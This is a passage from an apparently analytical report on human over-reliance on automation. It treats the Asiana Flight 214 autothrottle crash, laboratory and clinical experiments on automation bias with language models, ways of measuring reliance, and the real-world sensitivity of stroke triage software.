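| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | Flight level change engages |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | Trainee sets a target of 137 knots, with the autothrottle already in HOLD |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed reaches the target and keeps falling |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Aircraft is slightly below the normal path |
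| 19 | 219 | 122 | Four red runway lights show that it is far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | Instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Speed reaches its lowest point |
| 0 | – | 106 | Aircraft hits the seawall |

Asiana required a go-around if the approach was not stable by 500 feet. At that height, the speed was exactly right and the aircraft was only slightly above the normal path. But the crew continued the approach although the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, and the engines were turning at 24 percent of their rated speed instead of about 56 percent.

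As the aircraft sank, the trainee saw three of the four runway lights turn red. He later recalled thinking that a fourth red light would mean failing the flight and being embarrassed. He raised the nose to avoid going lower, and the aircraft slowed further. When the instructor finally pushed the levers forward, the engines needed several seconds to respond and had reached only about 92 percent when the aircraft hit the wall.

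### What the pilot expected

The trainee told investigators he believed the 777's autothrottle would always hold the selected speed while it was on, and that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would take over again when the pilot let go. He also expected it to apply go-around power if the speed fell to a minimum, as the alpha floor feature does on the Airbus A320. He had become an A320 captain in 2007 and began training on the 777 only in March 2013.

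These beliefs were close to the truth. In its speed mode, the autothrottle does hold the selected speed. The 777 also has a "wakeup" feature, which Cox, an NTSB investigator on the crash, describes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. It engages the autothrottle automatically if the speed stays below a threshold for one second, but it does not work in HOLD. On this approach, the threshold was 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed of 132.

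Flight 214's airspeed fell below 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact. Based on the NTSB's tests, the aircraft would probably have avoided hitting the ground if the pilots had started a go-around 11 seconds before impact. The autothrottle's wakeup function would therefore probably have saved the aircraft if it had worked in HOLD mode.

Cox gives three reasons why many 777 pilots did not know about this exception. Boeing's operations manual was unclear about it, and the slides used in training left it out. Simulator training demonstrated the wakeup feature but not the case where it fails. That demonstration may have misled pilots, who saw the protection work and had no reason to ask when it would not.

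Asiana's instructors gave investigators mixed answers about the autothrottle. The chief 777 pilot knew that it gave no low-speed protection in HOLD mode and thought the airline's other pilots knew this too, although the training course did not cover it. Three captains who trained other pilots also answered correctly, but one had learned it only after the crash. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 had not known until Boeing updated the manual in 2012.

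A test pilot at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had the same wrong belief about the autothrottle as the Asiana trainee. In 2010 the pilot, who had 500 hours in the 777, was flying a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle logic is essentially the same. The pilot started a flight level change, interrupted it to avoid other traffic, and then saw the speed falling. An FAA official told the NTSB's hearing that the pilot expected the autothrottle to activate by itself, and that the pilot let the speed fall further to see what would happen. The autothrottle didn't activate, but the test pilot was watching the speed.

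The test pilot reported the problem within the FAA, and European regulators also became concerned. Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, later wrote that "nothing was done" for the 777. His claim seems too strong, given the simulator instructor's account of the 2012 update, but the NTSB still judged the 777's documentation inadequate in its 2014 report on the crash.

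Other evidence counts against the trainee. One of his ground instructors had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and told students about it, apparently including him. The warning was poor, since the instructor called the behaviour an "anomaly" and did not understand that Boeing had designed it that way. But the trainee also admitted to investigators that he was not confident in his understanding of the 777's automation and needed to study more, which gave him a stronger reason to monitor the speed.

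### Asiana's account and Boeing's

Asiana and Boeing each sent the NTSB their conclusions in March 2014. Both said the crew had failed to maintain a safe speed, but they disagreed about what else had contributed to the crash.

Asiana wrote that its pilots were "thoroughly trained", in a passage quoted by GeekWire. The airline blamed inconsistent automation logic for disabling the speed protection. It said the low-speed alert came too late and air traffic control had overloaded the crew. It also quoted a test pilot who thought the autothrottle "was not working right". According to AINonline's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014), the airline wanted the FAA to require an audible low-speed alert early enough for a go-around at low altitude.

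Boeing replied that all the aircraft's systems were "functioning as expected" and had not contributed to the crash. It pointed to "numerous cues", visual and tactile, that the speed and thrust were wrong. A spokesman told Claims Journal (2014) that the accident was solely the crew's fault and that they would have avoided it if they had aborted the landing, as the airline's procedures required.

Each company left its own contribution out of its account. Asiana, the deployer, had trained the pilots and set the policy on how much automation they used. Boeing, the provider, had written a manual that did not make the exception clear.

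Boeing was right that nothing had broken. In the terms used for the pharmacy tool, there was a scope gap, because the autothrottle stopped controlling speed in HOLD, and a missed signal, because the display showed the word "HOLD". But "functioning as expected" describes what Boeing's engineers expected, while Asiana's complaint was about what a pilot would expect. A US court applying the consumer-expectations test would consider the pilot's expectations.

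HOLD lets pilots adjust the power briefly by just moving the levers, whereas on older models, Cox explains, they had to disconnect the autothrottle first. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports Boeing's statement that it had followed the principle of leaving the pilot ultimately in charge for more than 30 years. An autothrottle that took the levers back could work against a pilot who had closed them on purpose. This is a good reason to let pilots override the system, but it does not explain why protection against a dangerously low speed should end without a more noticeable warning.

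### The NTSB's findings

The NTSB adopted its report on 24 June 2014. It named four things as the probable cause, all of them acts or failures of the crew:

- They mismanaged the descent.
- The pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control.
- They did not monitor the airspeed adequately.
- They started the go-around too late after realising that the aircraft was too low and slow.

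The NTSB then listed five contributing factors. The first was that the autothrottle and autopilot systems were complex and inadequately described in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, which made a mode error more likely. The others were the crew's non-standard communication about those systems, the trainee's inadequate training in visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and the crew's fatigue.

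The mistake about HOLD therefore appears in both of the NTSB's lists, with the trainee's action under probable cause and the reasons for his mistake under contributing factors. The order of the lists is not a ranking of blame, because the NTSB doesn't decide fault or divide it by percentage.

Asiana welcomed the result in a statement carried by GBH's *NTSB* (2014), saying that the NTSB had "properly recognized the multiple factors". Boeing rejected the finding that the automated systems had contributed to the crash, according to ATW's *Boeing*.

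Board members differed in emphasis. Sumwalt wrote that the pilot "expected the airplane to do something that it wasn't designed to do". At the board meeting, he said he did not consider this a case of crew competency, FlightGlobal reported. He also said he had asked the head of 777 training at a large airline whether pilots generally knew that the autothrottle would not wake up in HOLD, and was told they did not. According to AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'*, Sumwalt accepted that a pilot could have worked out the logic by piecing the documents together, but said the documents did not present it clearly. Christopher Hart, the acting chairman, said that "the human must be the boss" even in a highly automated aircraft, and that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand.

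### A careless crew or a failed team

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, contrasts two models of human error. In what he calls the old view, a system is basically safe, and accidents happen because someone in it is unreliable. In the new view, a person's error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the design, training or organisation, and investigators should ask why the action made sense to that person at the time.

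Woods and Sarter are close to the new view. They treat crew and automation as one team and describe many accidents as failures of coordination within it. They also list what designers tend to say after such accidents, including that the equipment "performed as designed" and that the humans behaved erratically. Boeing made much the same argument as these designers in its submission sixteen years later.

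Many pilots and investigators found it hard to excuse the crew. Deborah Hersman, then chair of the NTSB, stressed that the crew had a duty to monitor the flight (Thomas, 2013, *Pilots should have been monitoring speed*). Barry Schiff, a former airline pilot, told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that whether the autothrottle was working was "almost irrelevant". He asked why two pilots had sat there and let the speed get so low. Cox accepted that the documentation was poor but raised the same question. The day was clear, the runway was in full view, and 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and someone pushing the levers forward.

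This objection is strong because it holds even if the trainee's belief was reasonable. Pilots watch the speed on every landing, partly to catch unexpected behavior by the automation. Similarly, a crew that followed the 500-foot rule would have abandoned the landing without needing to know anything about HOLD.

However, the misunderstanding and the poor monitoring were connected. The NTSB concluded that the crew's insufficient monitoring likely resulted from expectancy, a heavier workload, fatigue (it was about 3:30 a.m. in Seoul) and reliance on automation. A pilot who believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check the speed, and experiments on complacency show that people often check reliable automation less. The airline also wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and Cox notes that they had followed that policy throughout their careers. Continuing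 the unstable approach at 500 feet was also common practice, since industry figures showed that crews continued about 97 percent of such approaches.

The 777's safety record can support either explanation. The plane entered service in 1995 and had no fatal accident before this one, although many of its pilots apparently did not know about the exception. A misunderstanding that common can't have been enough to cause a crash on its own, and ordinary attention to the speed probably protected other crews, as it did the FAA's test pilot. Woods and Sarter would also expect such crashes to be rare, because they argue that skilled operators usually make up for poor design and that an accident needs several unusual circumstances to coincide. This one needed a high approach, a missing glideslope, an altitude setting above the aircraft and a flight director left on.

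The last 20 seconds are harder to attribute to the wrong belief. The instructor recalled noticing a speed of about 120 knots at roughly 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. The aircraft passed that height about 18 seconds before impact, but he did not push the thrust levers forward until about 11 seconds later. The NTSB attributed the delay to surprise, non-standard communication and confusion over roles, since the pilot being trained was flying while the instructor was in command.

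The joint-system explanation therefore seems to explain better how the aircraft became slow without anyone noticing, while the failure to act seems more the crew's own. Asiana had some part in that failure too, because it had not had the instructor supervise a trainee in normal service while a more experienced instructor watched. Elish's moral crumple zone does not fit the crew well, because they could have moved the thrust levers at any time. They did, however, have little control over how Boeing and Asiana had explained the autothrottle.

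Woods and Sarter also warn about hindsight. A reader who knows how the flight ended looks straight at the falling speed, while the crew had to notice it among everything else they were attending to. This is a good reason to doubt that any competent pilot would have noticed at once, but it is a less persuasive excuse for missing the speed altogether, because speed is one of the few things every pilot must keep checking during a landing.

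### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made 27 recommendations, which addressed both explanations. It asked Asiana to let its pilots fly manually more often, so that they would be better at noticing and correcting a loss of speed. Several of its 15 recommendations to the FAA concerned the automation itself. The text appears in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014):

- **A-14-37:** Require Boeing to develop better 777 training on the autothrottle's modes and on when it activates automatically.
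- **A-14-39:** Require Boeing to revise a stall-protection demonstration in its training manual so that it also shows when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed.
- **A-14-42:** Conduct a special design review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and use it to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive.
- **A-14-43:** Set up an expert panel to develop design requirements for low-energy alerts that take account of the phase of flight.

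The first two recommendations would correct the pilot's mental model. A-14-42 instead concerns whether manufacturers could make the automation behave more as pilots expect. A-14-43 would help even a crew whose mental model was wrong. The FAA's own documents show what happened to the fourth recommendation, but it is less clear what the FAA and Boeing did about the first three.

The aircraft already had a low-speed alert, although the regulations of the time did not require one. Boeing had designed it to prevent a stall in cruise, where a pilot has thousands of feet in which to recover. Near the ground, a useful alert has to account for speed, height and the time the engines need to respond. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so Flight 214 lost about 43 percent of its kinetic energy when it slowed from 137 to 103 knots. It had almost no height left to convert into speed, and its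 engines had been idling.

In January 2018, more than three years after the recommendation, the FAA gave the task to an industry and government panel in *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee-New Task* (2018). The panel's report, Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), found that existing alerts might come too late on a normal landing approach, and that under existing rules the first mandatory alert could be the stall warning. It proposed a rule requiring a "timely low energy alert" in any normal landing configuration, whether the autopilot or a person is flying. The rule would let manufacturers combine the alert with automatic protection, such as an autothrottle that adds power.

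No panel member dissented, and the FAA's advisory committee accepted the report unanimously in March 2021. The FAA lists the recommendation as "Open" on its page for the *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021). The proposed rule would apply to new designs and to major changes to existing ones, so it would not by itself require airlines to change the 777s they already fly.

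## Experiments on over-reliance

The Asiana crew stopped watching their airspeed, probably in part because the autothrottle normally controlled it. Psychologists have recreated this kind of situation in laboratories since the early 1990s by giving people an aid that usually works, letting it fail, and counting how many notice.

### Why people stop checking

A check costs time and attention whenever someone makes it, but it pays off only when the system is wrong. It is worth making when

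p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that something is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose one hospital admission form in 1,000 gives a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Rechecking the form takes $1 of the pharmacist's time and catches the mistake nine times in ten, and a wrong dose does $20,000 of harm on average. The check is then worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $18, and the pharmacist should make it. But a pharmacist who believes the dosing tool has already verified the weight might put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 100,000. The same check then seems worth 18 cents, less than the $1 of time it takes.

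Another pharmacist might know the true error rate and still skip the check, because the patient bears most of the harm. If a missed error would cause the pharmacist only $500 worth of trouble at work, the check is worth 45 cents to them. Stakes seem to affect reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites research suggesting that people over-rely less when a mistake could embarrass them, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

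Experience can also discourage checking. A pharmacist who checks 500 forms has a 61 percent chance of finding no wrong units (0.999 to the 500th power), and may conclude that the checks are a waste of time. The tool's silence is also misleading, because it is good evidence that the dose is within the maximum but almost no evidence that the unit is right. If one sheet in 200 exceeds the maximum dose and the tool stops 98 percent of those, a sheet that passes has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it.

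People also copy their colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of people who see whether others verify AI output. In the simulation, making checks easier did not by itself prevent widespread over-reliance, because people still imitated those who did not check. Making checks visible to others helped. The simulation has not yet been fitted to data from real workplaces.

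*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study in which 66 percent of employees trusted a language model's output without checking it. People may check more when they have a tool for it. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. However, some participants with high trust in chatbots checked the chatbot's answers by asking it again, which is a weak test.

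### The first laboratory tests

Researchers call it "complacency" when an operator poorly monitors automation that they expect to work. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested for it in a flight simulation, where participants did other tasks while an automated system checked for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one.

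When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently with either system. Steady reliability therefore caused complacency only when other tasks competed for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, also reports that complacency occurs under these conditions. It found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

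Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied omission and commission errors in 80 students flying a basic simulator. Half had only the instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. It sometimes missed an event that the instruments showed, and students who then failed to respond made an omission error. It also sometimes recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students who followed the recommendation made a commission error.

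Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with a computer aid had much lower response rates than students who relied on the instruments alone. The aid seems to have partly replaced the students' own monitoring. Such aids may still do more good than harm overall, since one that rarely fails may prevent more errors than it causes.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a system that works. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse" in 1997. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If one sheet in 1,000 has an error, and an alarm catches every error but also sounds for 1 percent of good sheets, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Staff will soon learn to dismiss all the alarms, including the real ones.

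The field usually uses the standard that John Lee and Katrina See set in 2004. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty, and argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Calibrated trust in the pharmacy tool would be high for its arithmetic and absent for its handling of units, so no single level of trust is right for the whole tool.

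It is less clear whether greater trust leads people to check less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that few studies have tested this in everyday chatbot use, where checking a fact is quick and may become a routine. People can check routinely without distrust, as pilots do when they read out the landing checklist on every flight.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Recent experiments often plant errors in the advice of a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could use their usual resources and choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors,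 three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other doctors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

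The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but it had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice. A doctor who rejected a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone might still have scored lower than one who was shown the right answer.

Experience seems to reduce over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

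| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have had little idea which radiologists could catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. However, the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 was artificial.

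*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found an even stronger effect of training. More senior residents had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Access to AI can also change whether people answer a question at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI model in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

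In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, participants declined 1 percent, compared with 35 percent without AI. The advice also made people more confident and less accurate. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 while the rate of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

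Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually sensible, so they chose questions on which the advice was wrong to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation. This seems to work only partly, because participants had no obvious way to know the advice was wrong, and some stronger models the researchers tried got most of the questions right. A person who expects a chatbot to know about films may be making a reasonable guess, but that doesn't explain why almost nobody held back on such obscure questions.

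### People who relied well or too little

In other experiments, people used AI well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7 percent for the final answers.

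Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of their opportunities, and AI misled them into dropping a correct answer in 1.7 percent. But when one AI teammate agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5 percent of the time.

These players had advantages that many operators lack. They knew the subject, discussed each answer with teammates, and saw which AI agents had been right in earlier rounds. They also expected AI mistakes because the organisers had chosen questions that are difficult for AI systems. The tournament suggests that people can supervise AI well under good conditions, but a pharmacist on a late shift works under very different ones.

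In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 doctors, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, so doctors with access to it missed most of the possible benefit.

Another trial looked for over-reliance in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have caught them.

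People can also rely on AI both too much and too little in the same experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected about 28 percent of its correct advice and accepted about 61 percent of its wrong advice.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. Suppose two pharmacists each review 100 sheets, and the tool is right about 90 of them. The first accepts the 90 right results and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second rejects 10 right results and accepts the other 90, including all 10 wrong ones. Both agree with the tool 90 percent of the time, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 20.

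Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people short reasoning problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant that randomly gave either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

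That figure makes over-reliance look worse than it was, because many people would have been wrong without any help. Participants without AI got only 45.8 percent of the problems right. Accuracy with a faulty assistant was 31.5 percent, about 14 points lower, and participants consulted it on only about half of these problems. If the whole drop came from the problems where they consulted it, the wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations, not 80.

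Similarly, in the trivia tournament, more than 92 percent of the teams' final answers matched an answer from at least one AI teammate, although the teams were rarely misled.

Researchers have therefore developed other measures, several of which need to know what a person thought before seeing the advice:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Switch fraction | How often people change their first answer after seeing the AI's |
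| Weight of advice | How far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's |
| Over-reliance | How often people accept wrong advice |
| Under-reliance | How often people reject correct advice |
| Relative AI reliance | How often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer |
| Relative self-reliance | How often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong |

The last two come closest to showing whether a person can tell good advice from bad. But they require people to answer once before seeing the AI's advice, which may itself make them think harder, whereas in most workplaces the AI's answer is there from the start. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used the two-step method, and 20 relied mainly on novices.

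All of these measures record how people respond to an answer. To measure an omission error like the pharmacist's, researchers have to leave a problem unmentioned and see who finds it, as Skitka and colleagues did. Most of the recent experiments test commission errors. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking whether people verify an output, which would help measure both kinds of error.

### Training, explanations and other remedies

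Training alone does not seem to reliably prevent over-reliance. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when given flawed advice. Experiencing actual failures may work better. The monitors in the 1993 experiment stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, and the trivia teams improved as they saw their AI teammates fail. When their AI teammates disagreed, the teams picked the correct one more often as the tournament went on, up from 27.1 percent of cases to 75 percent. Gor and colleagues did not compare these teams with teams that got no feedback on their AI teammates' failures, so other kinds of practice may explain some of the gain.

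Explanations have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists several common types of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interfaces made people follow the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Between two of the interfaces, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. Such a change can still raise overall accuracy when the AI is usually right, but it is a bad one if the AI's rare errors are the dangerous ones.

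Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own judgment first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists these among the remedies that helped. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. Those asked to question the AI's assumptions over-relied least, and those asked "what if" questions over-relied most. The difference was small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither group differed significantly from people who received no prompt.

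Another approach is to hide the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77 percent of the correct ones and 61 percent of the incorrect ones. People who instead answered smaller parts of the problem, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same signs of over-reliance, but they gained much less on the questions the model got right.

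A warning about a specific case may work better than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors reviewed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with three planted errors. Half were told how accurate the model was on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the rating is also an automated check, and doctors could come to rely on its green light as the pharmacist relied on the green tick.

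In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants overrode faulty advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. Payment and feedback also raised unaided accuracy from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. The incentives made people think harder, but accuracy with a faulty assistant was still below the unaided level, by about 19 points in the paid group and 12 points in the unpaid group.

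In their third experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants with AI then declined 8 percent of questions instead of 2 percent. They were still wrong so often that they lost about 6 cents per question, although declining every question would have cost them nothing.

The prospect of having to answer for mistakes may reduce over-reliance less than people expect. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots in a simulator accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from an analysis after the experiment and may only mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible.

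### Whether a common lapse is careless

These experiments could help an operator accused of negligence, because it seems unfair to call one person careless for missing an error that most trained people miss in the same conditions. In the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but few people would conclude that most experienced radiologists are negligent.

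The usual reply is that a duty to check exists because people expect lapses. A hospital asks a pharmacist to sign each dosing sheet because tools fail and colleagues make mistakes. If the hospital excused the pharmacist because such lapses are normal, the signature would protect nobody. Usual practice can also fall short of what people should do. American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm, which is close to the calculation for the admission form. When the patient's loss is counted in full, a $1 check that prevents $18 of expected harm is worth making, even if every pharmacist on the ward skips it.

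This reply is convincing when a check is short and specific and the operator knows they are responsible for it. It is weaker when the operator must stay alert for hours while doing other work. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation well when it was their only task but poorly when they had other tasks as well. An employer who adds other tasks therefore makes the duty harder to fulfil and should expect lapses. If those lapses are predictable enough to justify the duty, the hospital and the provider can plan for them.

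The experiments are also limited as evidence about a particular operator. A jury would need to know how often similar professionals miss a similar error in similar conditions, and many laboratory studies use novices or systems that fail unusually often. The operator's own memory may also be unreliable. The pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. An operator can sincerely testify to having seen a confirming reading that never appeared, so a log of what the screen displayed may be better evidence.

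## Stroke triage software and what it does not check

Few of the recent experiments tested what people do when a system gives no signal about a problem. Stroke doctors are in that position whenever their software sends no alert. The software looks for large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage in one of the brain's major arteries and a common cause of stroke. Doctors can often remove the clot, but brain cells die while the patient waits, so hospitals have quickly adopted tools that involve a specialist sooner. *Seconds to Save Lives with Viz.ai* (Chess and Rosenberger, 2024) reports that more than 1,400 hospitals had adopted the company's system by 2024.

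### What the software does

A patient with a suspected stroke often has a CT angiogram, a scan in which injected dye makes the arteries visible. A radiologist reads it and phones a stroke specialist if an artery is blocked. Triage software analyses a copy of the scan in parallel. If it detects signs of a large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage in a major brain artery, it alerts the stroke team or moves the scan up the reading queue. It does not diagnose the patient, and it cannot clear a scan, because a radiologist still has to read every one.

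The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first tool of this type, Viz.ai's ContaCT, in February 2018. According to the agency's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *ContaCT* (2018), the software finds the large vessels in the image and measures how far the dye has filled them. Because a clot stops the dye, the software sends an alert and a compressed preview of the scan to a specialist's phone only if the filled length is below 60 millimetres.

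Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 scans, about half of them with an LVO. The software flagged 87.8 percent of the scans with an LVO (its sensitivity) and left 89.6 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity). For 44 of the LVOs it caught, hospital records showed when the radiologist had told the specialist. The radiologist did so an average of 59 minutes after the scan, while the software's alert took 7 minutes.

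Patients gain less time than that, because an early alert shortens only one of the steps before treatment. In a randomised trial at four stroke centres, patients reached the treatment room 11.2 minutes sooner, Radiology Business reported in *AI-powered stroke triage software meaningfully reduces treatment times, randomized trial finds*. The FDA's summary cites an estimate that each minute saved gives a patient 4.2 more days of healthy life on average, so 11.2 minutes would add about 47 days.

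The FDA also saw "no risk compared to standard of care" if the software missed an occlusion, because radiologists would read the scan anyway. This holds only if everyone acts as they would without the software. Yet the FDA noted in the same document that staff might use the output for diagnosis, and that flagged scans might delay the reading of other patients' scans. The agency relied on testing and labelling to control both risks.

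### The FDA's letter

Four years later, the FDA had reason to think that labelling had not been enough. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, a letter to health care providers dated 11 April 2022, it wrote that real-world information suggested providers "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices". It feared that doctors would rely on the software for diagnosis, or to evaluate vessels it was not designed for, and that delayed or missed diagnoses would injure or kill patients.

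The FDA made five recommendations to providers:

- Never use the software in place of a reading by an imaging physician.
- Recognise that it cannot rule out an LVO, so a scan it does not flag may still show one.
- Recognise that it can improve workflow when staff use it only to set priorities.
- Remember that it removes no scans from the reading queue, and that a physician still interprets the unflagged ones.
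- Know which vessels the maker designed and tested it for, and check the labelling or ask the maker if unsure.

The FDA gave no count of errors or injuries and did not describe the real-world information. The letter is therefore good evidence that the agency took the misunderstanding seriously, but not of how many doctors shared it. The FDA added a new study to the letter on 26 July 2023 and left the recommendations unchanged.

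### What the software missed at two hospitals

The study was Kunst, Gupta and colleagues' *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion … Algorithms* (2024), published online in May 2023. The American College of Radiology (ACR), which described the results in July 2023, said the FDA funded it. The researchers retrospectively compared the software's output with the original radiology reports for consecutive stroke scans from two US stroke centres, each using a different triage product.

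The results depend on which arteries are included. The internal carotid artery supplies the front of the brain, and the middle cerebral artery branches from it. Radiologists call the first segment of the middle cerebral artery M1 and the branches just beyond it M2. Kunst and colleagues calculated sensitivity for the carotid and M1, then added M2, and then added the other proximal vessels, including the basilar artery at the back of the brain.

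| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no software result | 79 | 20 |
| Sensitivity reported by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity, carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity with M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity, all proximal vessels | 59.9% | 59.4% |

At hospital B, the software slightly exceeded its maker's figure for the main vessels but missed about four in ten occlusions overall, mostly because it was not designed to check the other vessels. Hospital A's software also fell short in the vessels it was meant to check. Its maker reported 97 percent for the carotid and the middle cerebral artery, and a doctor could reasonably take "middle cerebral artery" to include M2.

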